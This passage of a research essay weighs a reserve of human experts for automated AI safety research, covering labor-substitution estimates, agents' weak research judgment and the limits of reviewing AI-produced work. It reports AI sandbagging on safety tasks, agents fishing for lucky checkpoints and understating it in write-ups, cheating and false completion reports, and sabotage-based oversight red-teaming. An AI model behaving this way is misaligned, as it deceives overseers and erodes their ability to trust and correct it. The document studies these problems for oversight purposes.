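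They then assumed instead that a useful experiment needs more computing power as the leading models get larger, and counted how many experiments near the size of those models each company had enough computing power to run. On the same data, the estimate became −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity near zero would make labor and large experiments almost perfect complements.

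The data can't distinguish between these. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always spent one third as much computing power on research as on training, which makes the number of large experiments constant by construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%, though the two figures may count different things. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the results, but a ratio that changed over the decade would. Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively the same under every alternative they tried, but when they recalculated the cost of computing, the baseline estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1 that separates complements from substitutes.

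Cunningham and colleagues call this evidence inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies randomly give research teams different amounts of labor and computing power. As a much cheaper option, they suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Companies could also ask managers about adding fifty experienced people.

These estimates compare people with chips during a period when AI did little of the research. Evidence on how AI labor combines with human labor comes mostly from software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers as they adopted AI coding tools and compared them with similar developers from a year earlier. Autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, increased lines of code written by 228%, saved sets of changes by 36%, and software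 releases by 10%. To explain the shrinking gains, the paper models software as a chain of stages, each combining the previous stage's output with fresh effort. The best-fitting elasticity of substitution between the two was 0.25. Together with the paper's other estimates, this implies that even unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by at most about 59%.

They call this evidence suggestive, and it comes from the oldest of the tools they studied. The same numbers underpredicted the effects of newer coding agents, which work alongside a developer, by about two thirds at the middle stages. The newer agents do some of the later work themselves, so the human bottleneck had moved to a later stage. An elasticity estimated from one generation of tools may therefore be of little use for predicting the effects of the next.

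Kwa got a higher figure with a different method. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding. If coding and other research work were perfect complements, they would have no reason to write more than twice as much code, however fast AI made it, because their other work could at most double. An elasticity of 0.3 could explain the eightfold rise only if AI had made coding about 114 times as fast and researchers now spent 3.5% of their time on it, which Kwa finds implausible. An elasticity of 0.5 would require a 23-fold speedup, and Kwa takes 0.5 as the lower limit.

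That limit depends on how much of the new code is useful. Kwa's rough correction for the wordiness of AI-written code reduces the increase from eightfold to 4.4-fold. If 23-fold is still the largest plausible speedup, the lower limit falls to just under 0.3, close to Demirer and colleagues' estimate. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the analysis. Both studies measure how coding combines with the rest of software or research work, which only roughly indicates how AI labor combines with expert judgment about safety.

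### The work AI cannot do

In the worked example, the choice between these low estimates makes little difference, since the reserve raises output by 100% at an elasticity of 0.25 and by 99% at 0.5. The share of research that AI can do matters more because it changes the weight on human labor, which the example holds at 0.5.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models human and AI labor as additive on tasks that AI can do. Across tasks they are complements, because research needs all of the tasks and people must do the ones that AI can't. The model combines the additive and bottleneck views of a reserve. Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, gives a reason to think real agents behave this way. So far they either do a task more cheaply than a person or can't do it at all, so spending more on them solves many problems cheaply and then stops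 helping.

Tadepalli uses an elasticity of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. The figure comes from the research group Epoch AI's model of AI automation, and estimates of this kind draw on how machines replace workers across the whole economy. Tadepalli's formula with this value, again assuming 50 people and 10,000 researcher-equivalents of AI labor, implies that the reserve would raise output by 94% if AI could do half of all research tasks, 31% if it could do 90%, and about 0.9% if it could do 99%. These percentages are illustrative and, like Tadepalli's model, leave out computing power for experiments.

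Economists call the remaining human tasks weak links because they limit the output of the whole process. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, writes that computers calculate very fast but people still decide which hypothesis to test, and that growth will accelerate only after the vast majority of weak links are automated. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, find a similar pattern in US history, where automation helped mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. A human reserve would therefore be most valuable while a moderate share of research still needed people, and would lose its value quickly as the last few tasks were automated.

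That period could be short. Tadepalli estimates the share of tasks AI can do from METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks a model completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do. If 10% of research tasks required people today, three doublings would bring that share below 1% in about 13 months. A reserve that took a year to recruit and vet would arrive near the end of those 13 months.

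The calculation assumes that a task's difficulty for AI depends on its length, but some tasks may not fit this pattern. An expert might need only an afternoon to decide that a safety result is an artifact or that a line of research is not worth pursuing, yet AI might still be unable to do this reliably even once it can complete month-long engineering projects. METR measures its horizon mostly on software tasks with answers that can be scored, so the horizon is weak evidence of how quickly AI will take over choosing what to work on.

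## Choosing research problems and directions

Suppose a safety team worries that a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test. Someone has to decide that this worry deserves a month of computing power more than others do, determine what evidence would settle it, and build a measure, perhaps by comparing the model's behavior in obvious tests with its behavior in tasks that look like ordinary use. If the measure turns out three weeks later to track something uninteresting, such as prompt length, someone has to notice and stop the work. Researchers call the ability to make these choices well *research taste*. Agents can already do much of the work between these choices, so people in reserve might contribute most by supplying taste.

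### Why designing measures is conceptual work

In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes three kinds of work that people often lump together. *Empirical alignment research* means designing and running experiments once the goal is clear, such as testing which training methods raise a safety score. *Conceptual alignment research* uses theory or judgment to work out what to aim for, how to get there and how to measure it. *Direct alignment work* makes a particular AI system more aligned, for instance by auditing its training data or monitoring it during training. Cotton-Barratt compares empirical work to science and direct work to engineering.

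Researchers usually design benchmarks in the middle of an empirical project, and Cotton-Barratt thinks this is often the hardest part. He still groups benchmark design with conceptual research, because he sorts work by what it would take to automate it. An agent can check immediately whether it has raised a score, but benchmark design and theoretical research have no comparable test of success. It is also easy to imagine agents doing all the rest of empirical research while people still design the measures.

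Cotton-Barratt sees little need to speed up the automation of empirical alignment research, because it requires almost the same abilities as capability research, which companies are automating anyway. If it is automated before other kinds of research, he expects complementary work to become more important, especially specifying more precisely which metrics agents should optimize. Reservists could do that. But he would also like to automate conceptual research, for example by curating training data and building benchmarks of conceptual ability, and any success would leave reservists less to do.

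Some safety questions are hard to quantify. The LessWrong post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) gives the example of whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. Nobody can test that until the smarter models exist, so someone has to make an educated guess. The post also says that OpenAI caught its model GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperforming on safety research tasks. This makes it harder to know when to abandon a line of work, because a bad idea and an agent that is holding back can produce negative results that look the same. A person with good reasons to expect the idea to work might at least be suspicious of the result.

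### Giving agents an open question

Most comparisons of agents with people use tasks that a program can score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, wanted to test research work that a program cannot score. They gave an agent the research questions of two teams whose unpublished papers were under submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Because the papers were unpublished, the agent could not look up the findings or have learned them in training. Members of those teams then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

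One question was about the personas that language models take on and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model built for tabular data receives data unlike any it was given before. The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional credits for chips, its own computer and full web access.

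On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper scored 2 and the tables paper scored 1. Both scores are clear rejections, but the agents did some of the work well. They reviewed the literature, fixed crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments without human help. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed 12 collaborators beforehand. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled the ones the human authors had started with.

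The agents then gave up on these hypotheses too easily. They tested them on small datasets, some synthetic or hand-picked, and treated a failed test as proof that the idea was wrong. The personas agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Each spent less than half of its model budget. The agent working on tables tried a few signals from inside the model, found nothing, and concluded that no such signal could help, a conclusion the human reviewer called "a huge leap".

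The agents could also send drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. But the AI reviewers mixed the most damaging objections with many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims when they needed to start again with better data. An experienced supervisor could have told them which objection was fatal. It is less clear whether the AI reviewers could recognize good research, since they saw only bad papers and the agents' own reviewer rejected every draft.

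Two papers are a small sample, and the graders, who had already answered the question their own way, knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, in OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. The collaborators still disagree about whether the cause is a lack of creativity, poor judgment, or a tendency to lock in an early conclusion. The cause matters for a reserve because a supervisor could fairly easily tell an agent to keep exploring, but would need much more time to supply the missing creativity.

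### Trying to match a human invention

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a scored test that Epoch AI ran in October 2026, in which agents had to find their own research direction. Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new method of post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from a large body of text. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with a recent method developed by humans that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

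Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain over a strong baseline, and Fable 5's method brought no improvement. A more generous count puts Sol's share at 35%, but its method made training much slower, and the 15% figure compares methods after similar amounts of training time. Even this smaller gain seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol could see.

Both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", or saved versions of the model. In their write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, Sol did not mention them, and both exaggerated how new their methods were. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind in their agents, which kept replacing exciting claims with modest ones. One explanation is that Epoch's agents had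 a score to raise, while Kirgis's agents had only a standard to meet. If so, giving agents a measure to improve makes them more productive but also gives them something to game, and whoever designs the measure has to anticipate how they might game it.

Newer models, which probably had the human method in their training data, did better but still did not match it. Fable 5.1 started to implement the method and gave up after several experiments gave negative results. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are bottlenecks. Fable 5.1 also seems to have judged badly when to stop, as Kirgis's agents did, since it abandoned an approach that was known to work.

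Epoch compared the agents with a successful human project. Most research projects don't produce a method worth publishing, and a typical researcher with 3,000 hours of chip time might not have matched this one either. The test therefore shows that agents cannot yet reliably produce good new methods, but not that they do worse than the people a reserve could realistically recruit.

### How quickly agents are improving

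METR's November 2026 update is the main evidence that the gap is closing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the time horizon of public models now reaches up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers and doubles about every 3.6 months. They also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score.

One of those tasks, designing new evaluations, is close to what Cotton-Barratt means by conceptual work. METR gave models this task and had its own researchers grade the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rates newer models such as Claude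 Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Presumably, clearing the bar is easier than designing an evaluation METR would use.

If the next year brings as much progress as the last, agents could be designing decent evaluations by the end of 2027, but a shift between two verbal ratings is a weak basis for a forecast. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on hard-to-verify tasks. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original set.

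Other measures of planning ability are just as hard to interpret. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on work that Epoch's staff do regularly, including planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards used for people. The best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In an earlier attempt, AI failed every task that one Epoch researcher gave it from his own job. The two sets of tasks differ, so the results aren't directly comparable. The 65% average also covers graphic design, so it doesn't show how well the models plan research.

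Anthropic made a much stronger claim in June, saying that people were responsible for only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. This seems inconsistent with Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August, unless the two figures count different things. A count of decisions probably weights choosing what to try next in an experiment the same as choosing to start the project. Anthropic also said that Claude handles the incremental work between major shifts of approach. That leaves people with the few decisions that matter most, so they could make 5% of the decisions and still determine most of the research's value.

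### Many cheap experiments instead of taste

Perhaps agents don't need the taste to predict which directions will work if experiments take so little time and compute that they can try hundreds and keep whatever works. Agents worked roughly this way in the weak-to-strong and alignment-failure experiments, and human starting ideas did not help in the larger of the two. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a similar search at a larger scale, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Eighteen models made 153 runs, some lasting eight days. Kirgis and colleagues list this contest among the tasks where agents beat a human baseline.

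Computing power can replace research taste when a program can recognize a good result, but when only an expert can, undirected search uses more expert time than guiding the search would have. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 100 of an agent's research directions is good, and that an experienced person could narrow the field so that one in 20 is. Finding a good direction then takes 100 attempts on average without the person and 20 with them. At $3,000 an attempt, the model budget in the shadow evaluations, the searches cost $300,000 and $60,000, a difference that a large AI company would hardly notice. But if an expert needs two days to judge each result, the undirected search takes 200 days of expert time and the directed one takes 40.

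Kirgis and colleagues don't know how far progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended research rather than on improving well-defined scores. Capability research may need little open-ended research, because many of its goals can be measured with a score. That would help explain how progress at Anthropic could roughly double while agents still do badly at choosing directions. Safety research probably needs more, and the gap between capability and safety research could widen in crunch time.

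Agents might learn research taste through training. A program that could reliably judge research would provide the signal that reinforcement learning needs, and Kirgis and colleagues suggest this could lead to quick progress. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a common reply among researchers, that feedback on research taste takes too long to arrive. Even peer reviewers often can't tell how important an idea will be, so on this view AI judges and simulated research won't be enough, and only time and real-world impact will show which judgments were right.

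That reply also weakens the case for experienced people. They learned their taste from the same slow feedback, and in safety research some of that feedback does not exist yet, because nobody has had to align a system too powerful to correct. Human judgments of research are also noisy. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Many of those reviewers were poorly matched to the papers, and people who have spent months on a question should do better. Still, a senior title is only moderate evidence that someone can pick the right problem.

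### Who could direct the work

In late 2025, MATS Research, which runs a mentoring program for new AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the field. The interviewees described a shortage of senior people who could supervise others. Each senior person can mentor only a few juniors before quality drops, so organizations hire people who need little supervision and can set their own research agendas. AI has strengthened this preference because junior engineers often accept poorly designed AI-written code that someone has to rewrite later, while experienced engineers notice the problems and correct them. The interviewees expected demand for junior technical roles to fall within two to five years.

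MATS distinguishes "Iterators", who quickly run experiments on an established agenda, from "Connectors", who create new lines of research. When MATS asked organizations what they needed, they mostly wanted Iterators, but most technical organizations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over routine experiments. These are impressions and forecasts from a small group, and MATS had not formally checked how well its similar 2024 report held up.

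The supply of newcomers is much larger. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of published evidence from spring 2026, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety fellowships this year. It also finds that senior researchers are scarce, though this finding is based partly on the MATS interviews. A reserve of former fellows would be easy to fill, but they would need mentors during crunch time. If one senior researcher can mentor five people, eighty newcomers would occupy sixteen senior researchers who could otherwise be directing agents.

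So a reserve meant to direct research should probably be small and experienced, but general experience may not be enough. The people who judged the agents' papers so confidently had spent months on those same questions. An eminent researcher from another part of the field might not have seen that a dataset was unsuitable. This is a reason to choose reservists by problem rather than by general reputation, with perhaps three or four people who have worked on each of the questions most likely to matter.

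Experience outside an AI company also prepares people better for some jobs than for others. MATS's interviewees said that nobody outside the leading companies can study how to fit safety measures into a commercial model without making it worse at everything else, and that these companies mostly fill such roles from their own staff. This work makes up much of what Cotton-Barratt calls direct alignment work. Outsiders could contribute more to conceptual work, such as deciding what a test should measure, because much of it doesn't require knowing a company's internal systems.

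Newcomers could still be useful in smaller ways. In the shadow evaluations, the agents made some mistakes that people can spot without research taste, such as leaving most of their budgets unspent, ending their exploration early and writing papers longer than the conference allows. A careful person with a year's training could catch these mistakes, although better agent software might soon catch them too. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* finds that research managers are especially hard to recruit and argues that a good one doesn't have to be a great researcher. Experienced managers from other fields might therefore make good reservists if managing agents turns out to resemble managing people.

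Adding people who already work on AI safety to a reserve helps only if they would otherwise spend crunch time on less urgent work, or if preparation makes them more useful during it. Finding good candidates elsewhere may take longer than crunch time allows. Some of MATS's interviewees found even three-month fellowships too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who works well only under close supervision. They relied most on having worked with a person, or on the judgment of a trusted colleague who had. An institution that wanted reservists with good research taste would need to start working with them on real problems well before crunch time.

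## Checking what AI researchers produce

Somebody has to decide whether to believe the results, whoever chooses the research directions. Suppose an agent reports that a new training method halves the rate at which a model lies. A reviewer has to find out what the agent measured and on which model, get the right evidence, including the failed runs, and then rerun the experiment or try the method somewhere new. The reviewer then has to judge what the result implies for the model the developer wants to release. Agents can write reports far faster than people can read them, so checking seems like the obvious job for a reserve of outside experts.

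### Where checks break down

People read work less carefully as its volume grows. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". It also quotes an Anthropic employee who described days when everything breaks and who no longer knew what they had been working on. These are only two people's remarks, but they come from employees of the companies where a reserve would most likely work.

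Reviewers who do read the claim may not have the evidence behind it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out research with some autonomy. Twenty had released their code, but only nine had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. With the code alone, a reviewer can't tell whether a reported score came from a typical run or from the luckiest of two hundred. The agent's own write-up may not make this clear either. In Epoch's test, Fable 5 mentioned its reruns only in passing.

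This part of the job should be easier inside an AI company. Chan and colleagues point out that agents leave logs and written reasoning that make their work easier to audit than a person's. Reviewers still have to know what to look for, and agents make some mistakes that a person wouldn't. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of an agent that writes a test for scheming (the covert pursuit of a hidden goal) and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model being tested can infer the test's purpose from that name. Few human researchers would make this mistake, so few reviewers would think to check for it.

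Agents can rerun many of the experiments themselves if they have the computing power. But a successful rerun only confirms the result under the original conditions. The weak-to-strong method that failed on Sonnet 4 had worked on small models, so repeating the small experiment would not have exposed the problem. For safety work, the most informative test would give a powerful model a real chance to do serious harm, but nobody can run that test safely. People therefore have to judge from substitutes, and they judge less carefully when they face deadlines and long queues of work.

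### What happened when a company doubled its output

The best field evidence about review comes from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies 802 developers at a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double engineering productivity within a year, measured by the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that each engineer got accepted per month. The company did not limit spending on AI tools and reached the target after ten months.

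| | Before the target | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The company mostly closed the gap by letting AI tools review the code. About half of all pull requests got a human approval with no comment, both before and after the change.

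The available measures of quality did not get worse. Each developer reversed more changes than before, but the share of changes later reversed fell slightly. After an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow up with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss defects that take a long time to surface and code that is hard to maintain.

The study supports part of the bottleneck argument. Demand for review clearly exceeded supply, and He and colleagues describe human attention as the new bottleneck. But review did not cap output, because the company stopped requiring it. The bottleneck formula assumes that output can't exceed what people can oversee, so the extra code would have waited in a queue. Chan and colleagues' terms fit this case better. *Oversight capacity* is the ability to understand and control research, including expertise,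 staff time and monitoring tools. *Oversight demand* is how much oversight the work needs, and the *oversight gap* is the difference between that demand and the oversight people actually carry out. An organization with plenty of capacity can still have a large gap if it decides that checking takes too many resources.

That may be part of what happened here. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the study. If careful review takes a fixed amount of a person's time, adding reviewers should add careful reviews roughly in proportion. But a developer could review more than three a month when the average colleague submits 44, and the company could probably have had more human review by asking for it. Before recruiting a reserve to relieve a review shortage, an AI company should find out what its own staff are doing instead of reviewing.

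Demirer and colleagues found that the gains from AI coding tools shrank between writing code and releasing software. Among developers who used autocomplete and both kinds of coding agent, commits (saved sets of code changes) rose 180%, but the number of projects they worked on rose 50% and software releases only 30%. In four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, the number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not.

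Something after the coding stage clearly held output back. Demirer and colleagues infer from the way the gains shrink at each stage that it was human work, including review, but they did not observe reviewers. The gains could also have shrunk because developers started many small projects that were never worth releasing, or because new apps struggle to find users. The data also leave out most software that companies build for internal use, which is closer to how AI companies do research. He and colleagues did find a review shortage, but it did not limit output, so neither study shows that a lack of review limited output.

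Demirer told MIT Sloan that AI tools can relieve these later constraints as long as the process does not depend on technical or institutional knowledge. If so, people will increasingly be left with checking that requires knowing the institution, which is where outside experts are weakest.

### When a machine can check the work

In mathematics, people recently confirmed an enormous piece of AI-assisted work in a day. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language whose kernel, a small program, checks every logical step. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the code has about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. A prose version ran past 250,000 pages,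 and Alpöge decided not to publish it.

The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day based on automated checks, so nobody had to read its 17 million lines. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two tools confirmed that its final theorem was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as defined in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Several independent checkers accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

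The last condition for trusting the result was that Mathlib's definition match what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, which no program could establish. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the definition. Maier adds that volunteers read the definitions by hand to confirm that they leave out the points to which the hypothesis does not apply. If the definition had been wrong, the kernel would have accepted a valid proof of a different statement. Once the definition was settled, a few people could vouch for millions of lines of reasoning by reading a short text, a far wider span of oversight than in any of the worked examples.

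The volunteers were also a successful case of surge staffing. They already knew the tools, and Mathlib already had the definition they needed. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that only eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published the four questions to ask about such a proof. None of the volunteers needed a briefing from Alpöge, who by his own account had not mastered large parts of the argument. An AI company that wanted outsiders to be this useful in crunch time would have to agree on its tests and release its tools beforehand.

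Torres also describes a proof written in prose, which a kernel could not check. On the day Alpöge released the Lean code, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. AI can therefore help people find faults in long prose arguments quickly, but confirming that no faults remain is much harder, and a developer needs to do that before relying on a safety result.

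Safety research can use machine-checked proof for some questions, such as whether security software follows its specification. But nobody has a definition of "this model will not deceive its operators" that experts could vet the way they vetted Mathlib's definitions. Maier notes that nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain the whole proof. Mathematicians can still use the theorem, because a proved theorem is true whether or not anyone understands its proof. A developer who doesn't know why a safety method works has less reason to expect it to work on the next model.

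### Judgments that nobody can test

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, which have no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. These tasks are at the opposite extreme from proofs that Lean can check. People can reliably recognize a bus in a photograph, even though that task has no precise criteria either. They are much less reliable at deciding what an honesty test on today's models implies about a more capable model.

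Bowkis and colleagues imagine a developer that uses each generation of agents to help show that the next generation is safe. The final product is an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming. They assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, but argue that the assessment could still be persuasive and badly wrong.

Training agents to win human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves those they don't. Agents may also come to rely on arguments that no person can follow. Human scientists make undetected errors too. For example, physicists in the 19th century widely accepted, without good evidence, that light travels through a medium called the aether, until later experiments corrected them. In alignment, people might not discover an error until they release a dangerous system.

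Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29% of samples. These figures show that agents sometimes misreport work they can't do, but not that such errors escape notice, since the companies caught them. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. Their prediction that errors will become harder to find is based on reasoning about how training works.

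Their other concern is about combining results that are individually correct. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is scheming, then collects ten reassuring studies. Each study would be reassuring half the time if the model were scheming, and always if it were not. If the studies are independent, a scheming model would pass all ten about one time in a thousand, and the developer's estimate falls to about 0.02%.

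Suppose instead that all ten studies assume the same theory of how models behave, and that there is a 10% chance the theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model would pass every time. The estimate then falls only to about 2.5%, a hundred times higher than the earlier estimate, and ten more studies that assume the same theory would barely change it. Someone who checked the twenty papers one at a time might find no fault in any of them.

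The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). Carlsmith distinguishes checking the output from checking the process that produced it. To decide whether to trust a textbook on string theory, for example, a reader can work through the physics or can look at the peer review and the reputations of the professors who wrote it. Researchers rely on both kinds of checking when they judge a colleague's work, because they usually have good reason to think the colleague is trying to get it right. They have less reason to think so about an AI agent, so they have to examine its output more closely.

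Carlsmith describes three ways evaluation can fail. The agent may play to the evaluator's biases, the agent may cheat, or the evaluator may have no idea what to make of the work. How often this happens depends on the kind of research. Some research only has to raise a measurable score. Much of the rest resembles ordinary science, where experiments and mathematics have given experts a good record of telling sound work from unsound. Conceptual research is the hardest to judge because people can do little except think it through. Carlsmith considers a lot of alignment research to be like ordinary science, and suggests automating that part first and using it to develop better ways to evaluate the conceptual part.

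The disagreement is mostly about whether the experimental part is safe to automate. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even an apparently routine job such as automated red teaming, in which an agent tries to provoke bad behavior from a model, involves many judgment calls, including which behaviors to look for, how to set up the situation and how to interpret what the model does. The shadow evaluations partly support both sides. The agent working on tables made its error of judgment in the middle of an experimental project, but the human reviewer, who had worked on the same question, caught it. Carlsmith's plan seems workable as long as there are enough reviewers like that with time to read.

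Bowkis and colleagues suggest a way to test methods that might help people judge questions beyond their own expertise. Researchers would pick questions that specialists can answer and non-specialists can't, give non-specialists the method, and check their answers against the specialists' to see whether it helped. Outside experts could supply the specialist answers well before crunch time, without needing to know anything about a company's internal systems.

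*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, argues that structural barriers hold back useful automation of alignment research more than a lack of intelligence does, and that overcoming them depends on building institutional capacity. It criticizes the assumption that alignment research will speed up as AI becomes more capable, and the resulting forecast that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. If the paper is right, neither more agents nor more experts will help much at an institution that has not already learned to use them. The software company studied by He and colleagues is a small example. It had excellent tools and a clear goal, but a developer's output doubled only after about nine months of using AI. An AI company that waited until crunch time to start learning how to work with outside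 reviewers might not learn in time.

### AI reviewers and human second opinions

The cheapest response to a shortage of reviewers is to use AI reviewers, as the software company did. A developer can run as many as it can afford, and they don't get tired. In the shadow evaluations, however, AI reviewers did not single out the most damaging objections. The main worry is that AI reviewers make the same mistakes as the agents they review.

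*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured how far human and AI errors overlap. The researchers collected 35,613 judgments from 416 online workers on 3,957 questions, such as whether a model was being deceptive or whether an agent's plan was unsafe. The most common answer among three people was right 62.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. The human answer was right and Sonnet's wrong on 12.7% of the questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Somebody who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78% of the time.

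The two were both wrong on the other 22%. If their errors had been unrelated, this would have happened on only about 13% of the questions, so people and AI tend to get the same questions wrong. The errors of two AI models are more closely related, with a correlation of 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini, compared with 0.41 between a model and the human groups. A second model, even from a competing company, is therefore a less independent check than a person. Two copies of the same model would presumably be even less independent.

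Shi and colleagues then tried to use the difference through rules that decided, question by question, whether to accept the human or the AI answer, for instance by trusting whichever was more confident. They tested 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and answer sources. Even with the best rule for each combination, the results averaged 0.3 percentage points worse than always using whichever source was more accurate overall.

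People given AI help did worse when the AI's answer was wrong or an agent's plan was unsafe. In one version, raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, with reasons for each, and their accuracy on questions that Sonnet got wrong fell from 37% to 21%. Accuracy at recognizing unsafe agent plans fell from 90% to 81%, though raters became better at recognizing safe ones. The raters were online workers without particular expertise in AI safety, and Shi and colleagues do not claim that the comparison proves cause and effect. They also chose tasks on which models did badly, so the accuracy figures don't describe oversight in general. Still, experts who have to get through a long queue may also be tempted to accept a plausible AI answer.

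These results matter for a reserve because outside experts would join a company where AI reviewers had usually looked at the work first. If the experts saw the AI verdict before forming their own, they might lose much of the independence that made them worth calling in. Asking them to record a judgment first would take little effort, and it would show the company how often they disagree with the AI reviewers and who turns out to be right.

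### Testing whether the overseers understand

Chan and colleagues propose measurements that could replace some of this guesswork. In an *oversight red-teaming* experiment, a company would instruct an AI system to sabotage research in a sealed-off copy of its working environment, for example by corrupting an experiment, and count how often reviewers and monitors noticed. In an *oversight effectiveness retrospective*, the company would examine past AI-produced code and analyses and compare how many defects each level of review had missed. Both are laborious, and the experiment can't show whether an AI system would attempt sabotage without being told to.

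Either measurement would be better evidence of a reserve's value than the software studies. A company could run the sabotage experiment with its own staff, then repeat it with outsiders added. The outsiders would be worth having on call if, after a day of briefing, they caught problems that the staff had missed. If they caught only what the monitors caught, the company would not need to take up their time.

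In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield propose testing whether people understand the research they are responsible for. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and ask the group responsible to explain it without help from AI, much as students defend a thesis. No one person would have to know everything, but someone in the group would have to understand each important aspect. If the group failed, work on that piece and any release that depended on it would stop until they had fixed the problem. A unit that failed repeatedly could lose its authority to release models.

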